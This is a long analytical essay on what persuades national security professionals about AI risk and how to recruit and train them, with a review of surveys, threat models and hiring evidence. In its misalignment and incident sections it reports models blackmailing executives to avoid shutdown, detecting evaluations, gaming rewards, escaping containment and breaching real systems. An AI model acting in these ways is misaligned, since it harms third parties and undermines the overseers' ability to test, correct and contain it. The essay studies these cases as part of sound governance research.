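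Another article by Whyte draws on two large simulations with military and policy professionals. According to the VCU Wilder School, participants hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence when AI had authority to make decisions, but behaved much as they would in an ordinary crisis when it was only a tactical aid. Whyte concludes that familiarity with a technology is not enough, because people may still be unsure what it can do, who is in command and who is morally responsible.

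The hesitation may not have been a mistake. Asking for more intelligence before following an unfamiliar machine could be sensible, or it could use up the only hours in which a response would work. The people who thought AI could replace them are a clearer worry, but Whyte did not assign them that belief at random, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as how much they already used AI. Descriptions of who took part are also inconsistent, since the journal abstract mentions decision-makers from across the United States but not the three European countries. A crisis game is a poor match for most governance work, where someone drafting a testing rule, for example, has weeks to consult an expert.

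*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment from October 2023, long before today's models, on what would make American officers trust AI. In this method, the researcher shows people several descriptions whose features vary at random, then estimates how much each feature affects their answers. The respondents were officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the services will draw future generals and admirals. Each read nine descriptions of a large war in which the Army used a new AI-enabled technology against an equally strong enemy. The descriptions varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how much control humans kept and how many civilians died.

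On a trust scale from 0 to 1, the highest level of civilian deaths lowered trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest. Trust was 0.11 higher for the most precise systems than for moderately precise ones, and 0.09 lower for fully autonomous systems than for those that shared control with a human. International regulation raised trust by about 0.1 over no regulation. American regulation raised it almost as much, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Trust did not clearly change when the officers learned that China or Russia had adopted the technology.

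These officers did not trust AI automatically, and what they cared about seems reasonable. But the sample was small. *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko's earlier account of the same survey for the Modern War Institute, reports nearly 100 good responses and calls the group a convenience sample that does not represent the US military. It also presents the survey as a study of working with machines on the battlefield, whereas the 2026 article applies it to strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a war. The officers had read about a technology used by Army forces, and might feel quite differently about an AI that advises the president. Lushenko argues that such attitudes probably carry over from one level of war to another, and invites colleagues who doubt this to test it.

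A month after the war-college survey, nearly 500 trainee officers at American universities took part in the same experiment. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept inaccurate systems, especially when the systems helped the mission most. This mildly supports the idea that experienced people are more careful, though the two groups also differ in age and education.

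People can say sensible things about AI and still follow bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured behaviour rather than stated trust. The researchers asked 236 West Point cadets to identify aircraft from pictures, gave them advice from an AI or a human analyst, and let them change their answers. The comparison group was 702 young members of the public from nine countries, all with some university education. The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public. They were also nearly twice as likely to change an answer when the adviser had been extensively tested as when testing was unfinished, while testing made little difference to the public.

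The paper presents this as evidence that military education may help people trust AI to the right degree. But the result may partly reflect the cadets' greater skill at the task. In the practice round, they identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public only 52%, so the cadets had better reason to stick with their own answers. The public's data also came from 2022 and the cadets' from 2025. We can't infer much from either group about a retired colonel, who has far more experience than a cadet but may have had no AI training.

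### Analogies from earlier security work

Experienced people often compare a new problem with one they know. This saves time, but a comparison that fits one aspect of AI can be badly wrong about another.

A nuclear specialist might treat a model's weights like the enriched uranium or plutonium in a nuclear weapon. The comparison works fairly well for theft, because few organisations can produce the most capable models and an employee with access may be more dangerous than an outside attacker. Someone who has guarded a weapons laboratory will have useful ideas about vetting staff and requiring two people to approve a sensitive operation.

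The comparison between model weights and fissile material fails when inspectors try to keep count. At a nuclear plant, they can compare the amount of material on the books with the amount they measure, and a shortfall suggests that someone has taken some. Weights are a computer file, so a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. If a treaty required countries to declare their weights and store them securely, inspectors might find every declared file in order while stolen copies ran elsewhere. The advanced chips used to train models are more like fissile material, because they are physical objects that few factories can make and inspectors can count, though they have far more harmless uses than plutonium does.

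Business Standard notes that the parallel with nuclear arms control has attracted some leaders of the AI industry. Arms control shows that rivals can accept limits without trusting each other, provided each can check what the other does. Wasil and colleagues give reasons to study how earlier agreements handled these checks, but they compared institutions, and even a good inspection body needs something it can inspect. Export controls raise a related problem. The 2026 controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 temporarily barred the company from selling the models to foreigners. Customers normally send requests to such models over the internet and never receive the weights. An export-control veteran who thinks in terms of shipments would have to work out how to control a service that foreigners can use without anything being shipped.

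Cybersecurity is a closer comparison, and much of its routine carries over, including containing an attack and finding out who is responsible. But in June 2024, after federal officials and companies first rehearsed an attack on an AI system together, participants said that such an attack would need a different response from a typical hack, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). One reason is that an attacker can sometimes make a model misbehave by hiding instructions in a document it reads. Restoring the model from a backup, a standard remedy after an ordinary attack, would not remove that weakness.

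People who have spent their careers on rivalry between states may also look for a hostile government behind any large attack, and often they will be right. In the RAND exercise, participants who suspected that China was responsible favoured an assertive response, including steps to pre-empt Chinese action around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's rapid help to lock down networks. They did not think the United States could do both. Deterrence is also hard to apply to a rogue AI. A government can threaten an enemy's army or economy, but the participants had no idea what threat, if any, would deter the AI agents.

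The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) presents a survey project called the AI Risk Barometer, whose name partly recalls the physicist Arthur Compton. In 1942, Compton had to estimate the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. AI developers may likewise have to decide whether to take a risk on behalf of everyone else. Compton's colleagues could use known physics to calculate whether the reaction would spread, but nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI system more capable than any yet built would behave. An official who asks for the odds of disaster will therefore get a personal judgement, and another expert may give her a very different number.

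## Which AI risk arguments persuade national security professionals

The best evidence of what national security professionals already believe about AI risk is the AI Risk Barometer, a survey that the Institute for Security and Technology published in September 2026. Between 30 April and 15 July, 111 people answered more than 70 questions about AI. The survey did not test any arguments on them, so it can show which worries are common but not what would persuade them.

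### Who answered

The institute recruited through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. It sent 350 invitations, and about a third of recipients completed the survey, which took 30 to 50 minutes and paid $150. All respondents were based in the United States, and 87% were current or former government employees. That group had a median of ten years in government, and nearly a quarter had 20 or more. Almost half had worked for the Defense Department and about a third for the State Department. Some were former under secretaries or retired generals.

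Of the survey respondents, 93% had already dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% worked on AI risks and opportunities in their jobs. Recruiters should not assume that a colonel who has never worked on AI shares the respondents' views. People who think AI is important were probably also more willing to take the survey. The institute acknowledges this problem but suggests in its foreword that the size of the sample kept it from being too biased in either direction. Inviting more people from the same networks would not correct such a bias.

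The Future of Life Institute, which paid for the project, published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The survey team says that its funders do not determine its conclusions. The team also published the spread of answers, so its headline findings are easy to check, and several of them are misleading.

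### What they believe

Respondents' median best guess for the arrival of "AGI-like" systems, with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, was 2032, and 80% expected them by 2035. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a much later median of 2050, but it used a stricter definition. Respondents typically expected systems well beyond human level about five years after AGI-like ones, though twenty thought this would never happen. Seventeen people gave their early, central and late dates in an impossible order, so the survey team kept only their central guesses.

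When asked how likely it was that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, the median respondent said 33%. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release for the survey, reported this as 33% of respondents expecting it to happen. That is a different result, because if everyone had answered 33%, nobody would have thought loss of control more likely than not. According to *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026), one of the survey's authors went further at the launch event and said respondents were "very confident" that AI would escape human control in that time. But their answers varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 15% to 75%.

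Respondents were less worried about mass death. Only 26% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and most put the chance of human extinction in the next 50 years below 1%. Many seem to think that AI could escape control without killing millions. They may have been thinking of an agent that breaks out of a test and is caught a week later, or of people slowly handing decisions over to machines. When a former official says that loss of control is likely, a recruiter should ask her what she means.

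The best-known figure from the survey is that 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. That is about 34 of the only 56 people who gave usable answers to both questions, or three in ten of everyone surveyed. Respondents chose ranges rather than exact numbers. Of the 56, 45% chose a higher range for the risk than for their limit, 39% chose a lower one, and 16% chose the same range for both, so their estimates could be slightly above or below their limits. The survey therefore doesn't support one heading in its report, that most experts think the risk exceeds what they would accept.

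Respondents were split on whether to slow down, with 38% preferring a balance between speed and safety, 32% leaning towards safety and 29% towards speed. The gap between the last two groups is only about three of the 111 respondents. Some who think the risk is already too high may still doubt that American restraint would reduce it if China carried on.

In their written answers, respondents broadly agreed that the security community underestimates how fast AI is improving and that the government cannot independently check companies' claims. They disagreed about whether their colleagues feared AI too much or too little, and about whether the United States should try to win the competition or spend more on arms control. Several rejected AGI as a basis for policy and suspected companies of using the term to attract investment. A recruiter who starts by predicting when AGI will arrive could put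 these people off immediately, even if they would agree with her about testing.

### Misuse by an enemy

A security professional has to accept very little that is new to accept the misuse argument. Biological weapons and serious cyberattacks require skills that few people have. AI can supply some of those skills, so more groups and weaker states will be able to attack. If defences improve more slowly than attackers do, some of the new attacks will succeed. Governments should therefore test models for dangerous abilities and limit who can use the worst ones.

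Misuse of AI by adversaries was the most common worry in the survey, with 72% of respondents putting it among their top three threats to the United States. Automated disinformation was in the top three for 51%, and people gradually handing over control to AI for 39%.

The 25 people who answered the section on chemical and biological weapons were even more worried. Of these, 33% said AI already meaningfully increases the risk that someone will develop a biological weapon, and another 37% said it would within two or three years, for a total of 70%. The 33% and 37% shares each represent only eight or nine people. The Institute for Security and Technology's summary page gives this split correctly, but at the launch event a panellist, Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said that 70% thought AI already did so and 33% thought it would within two to three years. Mauro's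 account of the event repeats her figures. They cannot both be right, because respondents could choose only one answer and the two add up to 103%.

Hopkins also said she hears much less agreement about this risk from people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. Several respondents raised the main objection, that designing a pathogen is the easy part and an attacker still has to grow, store and spread it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which also received Future of Life Institute money, similarly warns that a high score on virology questions does not necessarily show that a model can help someone do harmful laboratory work. A former weapons inspector may raise this objection early in a conversation, so a recruiter needs a better answer than a test score.

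Cyber specialists have a different objection. They could accept the whole misuse argument and still conclude that the money should go on patching old systems rather than on AI governance. Of the 42 people who answered the cyber section, 90% called AI's ability to find and exploit software flaws a high or critical risk, but many expected AI mainly to exploit familiar weaknesses faster, especially at poorly funded water and power utilities. Most (81%) also expected AI to improve every kind of cyber defence they were asked about. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reported that respondents saw basic security failures as the likely cause of many AI dangers.

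Of these specialists, 93% chose some kind of standard. Only 26% chose mandatory federal requirements across all sectors, and the rest of the 93% preferred standards for each sector or a mix of federal and sector rules. The press release overstates the result when it reports 93% support for mandatory regulation.

### Theft of models by states

A foreign government that copies a frontier model's weights gets the result of a very expensive training run without paying for it. It can also remove the safeguards and study the model for weaknesses. This is an argument for companies to guard their models as governments guard weapons laboratories, which counter-espionage officers already know how to do.

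The further behind a rival is, the more it gains from stealing a model. The Institute for Security and Technology cites Stanford's AI Index, which puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at about 3 points in 2026, down from 17 in 2023. If the gap is that small, stealing a model might save China only a few months. Rivals can also train their own models on an American model's answers without stealing its weights. But a small average gap can hide a large lead in one important ability, such as breaking into protected networks. A state with few advanced chips would also gain far more from theft than China.

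The argument about theft also appeals to people who want the United States to build more powerful AI as fast as it can. Someone who accepts it may want better data centre security and no other restrictions. Agreeing with it therefore doesn't show that a candidate is suitable for a job that involves arguing for limits on what companies develop.

### Misaligned systems in military use

*Off Target* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), makes the most detailed case written for this audience. It begins with accidents that officers know. In 1991 a software error stopped a Patriot missile battery from intercepting an Iraqi Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriots shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. The armed forces responded with decades of work on testing, which has worked reasonably well for ordinary software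 because engineers can trace the rules a program follows.

Engineers cannot do this with a large neural network, which learns its behaviour from data. It can end up misaligned, meaning it pursues a goal its makers did not intend. CNAS describes a robotic arm that researchers trained to grasp objects by rewarding it when people watching through a camera approved. It learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it looked as if it was grasping. In another experiment, an agent learned to run through an obstacle course to a coin always at the right-hand end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right.

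An unreliable system usually gets safer as it gets more capable, but a misaligned one may get more dangerous. If a targeting system has learned to pick out the wrong things, improving it will help it find more of them. It may also have passed every test, because the wrong goal led to the same behaviour as the right one until conditions changed. Conditions change constantly in war, partly because the enemy changes them deliberately. Military users also want a model to deceive an adversary without ever deceiving its own commander, which is harder to train than plain honesty.

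CNAS supports this with tests of commercial models. In simulated companies, leading models regularly blackmailed an executive to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, showed signs of detecting that it might be under test in more than 80% of some alignment evaluations, compared with less than 10% for the previous version. The model misbehaved more when Anthropic suppressed the parts of it linked to this awareness. A test officer will see why this matters, since a weapon that performed better whenever an inspector was watching would be very hard to certify.

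The blackmail scenarios were contrived, as CNAS admits, and models have behaved worse in experiments than in ordinary use. CNAS argues that even a failure in a contrived test limits how much assurance a developer can give about realistic situations. This seems right, but a commander still wouldn't know how often the failure will happen in the field.

A commander may also accept the danger and deploy the system anyway. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Evidence that alignment is imperfect will not persuade an officer who agrees. CNAS therefore appeals to military advantage. It expects trust to replace capability as the main limit on military AI, so the advantage will go to whichever country has systems it can rely on. On this view, alignment research allows the military to use AI more. The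 argument gives no reason for restraint if a system turns out to be both reliable and dangerous.

Respondents to the survey agreed much more strongly about some particular uses of AI than about AI risk in general. Of those surveyed, 96% said that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, 70% wanted to stop AI from starting military action that could escalate into war between states, and 56% opposed lethal systems that act without human authorisation. Of the 42 people who answered the nuclear section, half thought the risks of putting AI into nuclear command and control outweighed the benefits. They most feared an accident, such as a false warning that leaders believe because they have no time to check it. A recruiter could start from a case like this, which requires no view about AGI, although someone who agrees about nuclear launch can still oppose every other limit on AI.

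### Loss of control

The loss-of-control argument goes further, because the AI system itself may become the adversary. CNAS identifies two situations that would be hard to reverse. A model with strong hacking skills might escape to outside computers. A misaligned model that helps build its successors might pass on its goals through the training data it writes or the tests it grades, and each generation could be more capable than the last. According to CNAS, escape was not a pressing concern as recently as 2025 because models lacked the necessary skills, but this was changing. It thinks security agencies may face the problem early, since they are likely to use the models that are best at hacking.

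An AI model's escape would end in disaster only if the model had a reason to escape, could get past its operators' defences, found enough computing power elsewhere and avoided being shut down there. A sceptic can accept the first two conditions and doubt the other two.

Other sceptics reject the argument's assumptions about how AI will develop. Federation of American Scientists staff describe three views of AI's future. People who think AI is a mirage expect today's limits to last, and worry that talk of runaway machines distracts officials from fraud and from tools that do not work. Those who think it is a normal technology, like electricity, expect large effects over decades but think people and institutions will stay in charge. They worry more about staff trusting flawed systems too much. Only those who see AI as a future autonomous power treat loss of control as the main concern.

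Most of the dispute is about what would count as evidence. A model that escapes a test shows that the test was badly secured if AI is a normal technology, but it is an early warning if AI is becoming an actor with aims of its own. The federation suggests asking what evidence would count against a proposal's assumptions and whether it would arrive in time to change course. Recruiters can usefully ask both sceptical officials and themselves these questions.

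In a slower version of the argument, people lose control gradually. Staff hand over more decisions to AI, forget how to make them and eventually cannot take them back. Some survey respondents described this, and the same number put gradual loss of human agency in their top three as put weaknesses in the security of AI systems. People who have seen a department forget how to do something after outsourcing it may find this version easier to believe than one in which a model escapes.

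### Instability between great powers

Two papers from 2025 treat advanced AI mainly as a problem of power between states. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, lists five problems: the sudden emergence of decisive weapons, broader shifts in national power, non-experts who can build weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own, and instability. Instability can arise without AGI. Leaders who believe that the first country to build AGI will gain a lasting advantage may race to build it, cut corners on safety or attack a rival who seems to be ahead, even if that belief is false.

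In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would let a rival gain control of superintelligent AI. Each would sabotage a rival project that came too close, first by hacking it and, if necessary, by bombing its data centres. Knowing this, each would hold back. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. To make it more stable, they want governments to be clear about what would provoke sabotage and to build large data centres far from cities.

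The comparison with nuclear deterrence turns an unfamiliar problem into one a nuclear strategist has spent years on. She will also see its weaknesses. Deterrence depends on each side knowing when the other has crossed a line. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, but sabotage of an AI project has to come before anything visible has happened. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they can't show how close the software inside it is to a breakthrough. A government might therefore strike too late, or bomb an ordinary project and start the war it wanted to prevent. Its rival could also spread the work across many sites or put it underground.

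In the survey, 54% of respondents expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and only 7% expected it to reduce that risk. While 61% wanted the United States to pursue arms-control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, respondents rated international coordination lowest among the listed ways to reduce catastrophic risk. A former negotiator may well also believe that talks are necessary but doubt that they will work. Other people instead conclude from the danger of a race that the United States must win it, which is one reason critics think security framing distorts AI policy.

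### Catastrophe before extinction

In 2024 CNAS advised security professionals to concentrate on catastrophic rather than existential risk. Its report *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024) classifies events by how well states can respond. Local authorities can handle an emergency, and regional authorities can handle a disaster. A catastrophe requires the highest level of state response, but the state at first can't cope or responds badly, and there is great loss of life or economic damage. An existential event overwhelms every state and ends in extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation.

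CNAS gave several reasons for putting catastrophes first. The AI capabilities that could cause them were closer to existing, and the risks were less speculative. Many were also versions of dangers the government already prioritized, such as biological attack, nuclear escalation and financial collapse, so agencies had people and budgets for them. CNAS also thought the dispute between people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms such as bias had led officials to overlook the risks in between.

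The survey fits this advice fairly well, since its respondents took catastrophe much more seriously than extinction. But nobody asked them which risk would make them change careers, so the survey does not show that the advice works. An official who puts the chance of extinction below 1% might still change careers over it because the stakes are so high.

The framing also leaves out risks that states can't manage by responding to disasters. A state can usually learn from one disaster and prepare better for the next, but not if the first loss of control is permanent. Anyone who takes that possibility seriously has to act beforehand. Crisis response also doesn't suit the slow transfer of decisions to machines, because there is no single event to respond to. An organisation that recruits only with arguments about catastrophic risk may end up with excellent crisis managers who see little point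 in its work on alignment.

CNAS also considered China the most underrated source of AI catastrophes, because of its record of mishandling crises and censoring news of accidents. That emphasis may appeal to American officials, but it would not have prepared them for the summer of 2026, when most of the serious incidents that became public involved American companies.

### What the 2026 incidents added

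In July and August 2026, several AI developers and the British AI Security Institute disclosed incidents in which models had gone beyond the limits of a test or other task, in some cases attacking real systems. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models breached three organisations during security tests. *WIRED* reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had also escaped containment. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, these cases showed that AI could carry out a hack from start to finish, deceive people and collude in secret, abilities that specialists had previously known only in theory.

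The incidents weaken the objection that dangerous behaviour appears only in invented scenarios. They are less clear as evidence that models have ambitions of their own. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack and concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored. This resembles the case of the robotic arm that learned to look successful, but it happened on a much larger scale and harmed another company. The loss of control was also temporary, since OpenAI found the agents and moved to contain them.

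The Institute for Security and Technology also questions what the instructions in these tests said. If they were badly written, the models may have been doing roughly what they were told. An experienced investigator would ask for those instructions before drawing any conclusion, and may lose trust in a recruiter who presents the incidents as proof of rogue AI.

The survey cannot show whether the incidents changed anyone's mind, because it was run only once. Its lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, said in the Institute for Security and Technology's press release that they all happened after the survey closed and that she was sure they would have influenced the results. But according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack took place on 11 to 13 July, just before the survey closed on the 15th. Hugging Face disclosed it only on the 16th, so respondents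 are very unlikely to have known about it. The survey is therefore a useful measure of opinion before the news. Several respondents said that their forecasts had shortened in recent months, but they were relying on memories of their earlier views, which people often recall badly.

Politicians, campaigners and AI company employees reacted, but their reactions don't show what officers or diplomats think. Advocacy groups asked for a federal investigation, a House subcommittee requested a briefing from OpenAI, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to keep its records. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though many of them were probably worried already.

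It would be worth asking the survey's cyber specialists again whether operators could regain control of an AI system that had gone beyond its intended scope. When they answered before the incidents became public, none were highly confident, 28% were somewhat confident, and 48% said it depended entirely on how the system was built. If the same people were now much less confident, that would be evidence of a change. If they were more confident because OpenAI had contained its agents, the incidents would have made the loss-of-control argument less persuasive.

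### Exercises and demonstrations

An organisation can have officials act out a crisis, as RAND did in its exercise about rogue AI agents, instead of presenting them with an argument. Experienced people can use what they know in such an exercise, and they may well believe a problem they discover themselves more readily than one a stranger describes.

An exercise also takes the disputed risk as given. The scenario in the RAND game required participants to treat the rogue agents as real, so their decisions do not show that anyone left the game thinking a rogue AI was more likely.

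In 2025 and 2026 the Federation of American Scientists held six roundtables, on subjects from nuclear command to AGI, and six briefings for policymakers and key offices. Several hundred people took part in the project. According to its summary, recurring themes included weak testing and slow institutions, and participants still disagreed about how fast AI would develop. The summary does not report any comparison of their views before and after. This is not a failure, because the organisers wanted a shared understanding rather than converts, but the attendance figures do not show whether anyone was persuaded.

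Demonstrations let officials see the behaviour itself. CNAS recommends that agencies run exercises in which a team plays a misaligned model with access to email or software code and tries to do harm without being caught. The main purpose is to test an agency's controls, but an official who watches the team succeed on her own network also learns that her agency is vulnerable, which she could not learn from a report on a simulated company. Because people play the model, the exercise shows what a hostile model could do on that network but not whether a model would try.

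Measuring persuasion would not be very difficult. An organisation could ask 50 officials how likely they think each risk is and whether they would consider working on it, then pick 25 at random to attend an exercise first. Three months later, before the other 25 attended, it would ask everyone again. A test this small would detect only large effects. If answers on loss of control had a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points, which is plausible given the spread of the survey's answers, a difference of less than about 17 points between the groups' final averages could easily be chance. Comparing each person's answers before and after would make the test more sensitive. The same design could compare arguments, with half the group reading about misuse and half about loss of control. Experiments such as Whyte's and Lushenko's varied the role of AI in a crisis or the features of a weapon,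 so they do not show which risk arguments persuade officials.

For recruitment, whether officials find a problem they know how to work on matters more than how likely they think a loss of control over AI is. An exercise might raise one official's estimate of that risk from 20% to 40% and still leave her content in her present job, while another whose estimate stays at 20% might apply for a post the next day because she has found such a problem.

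## Finding, assessing and training experienced recruits

An employer that wants an experienced recruit first has to identify the decision the recruit should influence, then define the role. The next steps are to search, assess candidates, make an offer, train the recruit and review the result after six months. An employer that starts with the search, perhaps because a well-known ambassador has just retired, may invent a job to fit the person. Suppose a think tank that works on international AI agreements is considering a former arms-control negotiator.

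### The decision and the role

The think tank should begin by identifying a decision by someone else that it wants the recruit to influence. For example, the goal could be to get inspections of large data centres into the government's opening position. The think tank would then know whom the recruit has to persuade, and could check afterwards whether it happened. A goal like "improve official understanding of AI" is too vague, because almost any activity would count as success.

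If a think tank hires someone to work on one specific decision, she could be left without a purpose, because talks can collapse and bills can die in committee. She may also know of a more important decision than the one her employer picked. The think tank could advertise one decision and let her propose a replacement in writing at the end of her first month. An advertisement for a director may only need to name a general area of policy, because a director has to handle problems nobody foresaw.

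The employer then has to ask whether the task needs a senior person. Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, reports that leaders of AI safety organisations found people with policy experience hard to hire, but that one to three years was plenty. Someone who tracks bills and drafts comments probably doesn't need twenty years of experience. A senior hire is worth paying for if the task requires experience that only a long career provides, such as having negotiated inspections with a hostile government.

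BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that hiring managers want a policy lead who has worked directly with government, has a strong network there and has a record of turning complex technical research into clear memos. Many former negotiators would meet the first two requirements but not the third. A think tank can keep searching for someone who meets all three, or hire a former negotiator and pair her with an engineer.

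OpenAI's *National Security Cyber Evaluation Lead*, a job advertisement, takes the second approach. The company wants an experienced leader to manage its relationship with the US government on cyber testing, while technical colleagues will often design, run and interpret the evaluations. Dividing the work makes many more candidates eligible, but the recruit has to rely on what her colleagues tell her. A small think tank may also have no engineer to spare.

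### The search

In 2026, two professionals trying to enter the field interviewed AI safety organisations about how they hire. They approached about 20 and heard back from 12. They published their findings after seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and one written reply, so the findings come from at most seven people.

Most of the hiring managers said they usually hired through personal connections. Open hiring rounds often disappointed them, producing either few applications or candidates who didn't know the field well enough. Those who had spent most of their careers in AI safety or effective altruism also found it hard to judge experience in government or consulting.

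These findings are weak evidence about policy jobs. Most respondents ran operations, finance or hiring, and they talked mainly about operations and management roles. A governance organisation may already know plenty of former officials. One established research organisation, which had just filled a post by referral, said it had no serious shortage. The interviewers also acknowledge that they were biased, because they believed in the shortage before they started and had considered creating a fellowship to address it.

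They later interviewed 25 more people, 18 of them experienced professionals trying to move into AI safety and seven from organisations in the field. This time, employers reported hundreds of applications for a single role, in one case 670. One interviewee said a CV gets 30 seconds. At that rate, reading 670 applications takes under six hours, but at five minutes each it takes about 56. Open rounds may therefore disappoint because employers don't have time to find the good applications. Some of the professionals also complained about advertisements that combined several jobs or used terms unknown outside the field.

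In a reply to the study, someone with more than 20 years in public health, mostly in American federal, state and local government, gave an example of the misreading. Several people had said that former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound for AI work. The official answered that public health staff constantly have to act on new problems with too little information. This is one person's account, and the remarks were made in general conversations and about particular projects, never about a specific job. Some officials probably are rigid, but an employer can find out by asking a candidate about a time she had to act without a rule to follow.

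Referrals are fast and give the employer someone who can vouch for the candidate, but they favour people the staff already know, who are unlikely to include many arms-control negotiators. An open hiring round reaches strangers but takes a lot of reading. For a senior post, I expect a third method to work better than either, though nobody seems to have compared them.

The think tank can ask ten respected people in arms control whom they would trust with the task, then approach the people they name directly. Two professionals in the later interviews, each with more than 25 years in government or international policy, knew groups of colleagues who were considering a move into AI safety.

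### Assessment and the offer

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewers score the answers on the same scale. According to SIOP's *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, a 2022 review by Sackett and colleagues found that such interviews may predict job performance better than any other method, including cognitive ability tests. However, Master HR's *Towards a Fuller Understanding of the Validity of Selection tools* notes that current research does not settle whether structured interviews work equally well for experienced and inexperienced candidates.

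Work tests show what a candidate can do, although people can improve their scores with practice. *Hiring Specialist*, a job advertisement from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, sets out a written application, a paid remote work test, and then an interview and references. One organisation said in an interview that candidates with impressive operations CVs had done surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background had excelled.

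Long tests can drive away the people an employer most wants. One senior candidate for a job managing a small team went through eight stages over eight months, including eight hours of work tests and a separate work trial. A paid test of about three hours would be easier to justify.

The negotiator's test could use a method from *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), in which an auditor directs a live video tour of a data centre to confirm that restricted chips are there. She would explain how a host government might cheat, which would show what she has learned in her career. She would also list what she would need to ask an engineer, which would show whether she knows the limits of that knowledge. She could do well without knowing any AI terminology.

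Employers disagree about how much to test for commitment to reducing AI risk. Some put it first because a recruit can learn the subject later. Others put professional skill first because they think anyone willing to accept the field's salaries and uncertain prospects is probably committed enough. Commitment matters a great deal in someone who will speak for the organisation, but little in someone who keeps its accounts. Five people involved in hiring, however, described questions meant to test commitment that in practice measured familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended. It would be better to ask the negotiator which limits on AI she would defend if her old department opposed them.

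The think tank has to decide how much extra to pay for outside experience when it makes the offer. Bidwell (2012), in *Paying More to Get Less*, compared external hires with people who moved into similar jobs from inside the firm. The external hires earned about 18 to 20% more but received lower performance ratings for their first two years, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why External Hires Get Paid More*. External hires who stayed longer were promoted faster, perhaps partly because weaker colleagues had left. ABA Journal's *Study Finds Outside Hires in 'Notoriously Mobile' Investment Banking Are Paid More* reports that external hires were also 61% more likely to leave involuntarily.

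Bidwell's results on investment bankers are a poor guide to how negotiators will perform, and a think tank may have nobody it could promote instead of hiring from outside. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a higher salary buys better work in the first year. A one-year contract would limit the harm from a bad hire, but a candidate with a secure job may refuse it. Before settling the candidate's duties, the think tank should also get legal advice about which former colleagues she may contact.

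### Weeks or years

Several people in the first interview study said that a competent senior professional can gain a working knowledge of AI safety in weeks, whereas professional judgement and outside contacts take years to build. Their best example was someone with no AI safety experience who was hired to manage an organisation's relations with other institutions, learned enough in weeks and reportedly made the organisation much more effective. Others in the study disagreed about research managers, and one argued that a strong project manager would struggle in that role without a research background.

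One reader, who had run a small AI safety organisation, doubted that experienced recruits could be trained in weeks. The reader thought this would take a great deal of individual mentoring, which probably nobody provides, or teaching materials that do not yet exist, and suspected that people who say "weeks" have low standards. A newcomer can reduce the field's competing views to a few bullet points and wrongly believe she understands them. The reader admitted making this mistake and having little management experience.

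Barnes's survey gives the optimists some support, as several respondents said that a course or fellowship can provide enough context for jobs outside technical research. BlueDot Impact says that employers see its free 30-hour course as a strong sign of motivation, but it is promoting its own course, and motivated applicants may still lack the knowledge they need.

The two sides may mean different things by "working knowledge". In a few weeks, a negotiator can probably learn enough to follow a meeting and know which colleague to ask, but she is unlikely to learn enough to judge alone whether an evaluation supports a company's claim that its model is safe. An employer can also act on the sceptic's point about mentoring by paying an engineer to mentor recruits and testing whether it worked.

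### A 12-week plan for a former negotiator

The plan in the table is illustrative and untested. Its topics come from published courses, but it takes longer than most of them. BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance* takes about 40 hours and requires no technical background. AI Safety Fundamentals' earlier *AI Governance Course* took around 60 hours, at five hours a week, with eight weeks of reading and discussion followed by a four-week project. *Introducing Deep Dive, a 201 AI policy course* describes eight weekly sessions, each with two to four hours of reading beforehand.

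| Weeks | Topic | Hours | Hours with technical partner | What she produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | How developers train models | 16 | 4 | A two-page explanation for a former colleague |
| 3–4 | Evaluations | 16 | 4 | A small test of a public model, run with two different prompts |
| 5–6 | Disputes about AI risk | 16 | 2 | A memo defending the view she finds least convincing |
| 7–9 | Verifying an AI agreement | 24 | 6 | A list of inspection methods and ways to defeat each |
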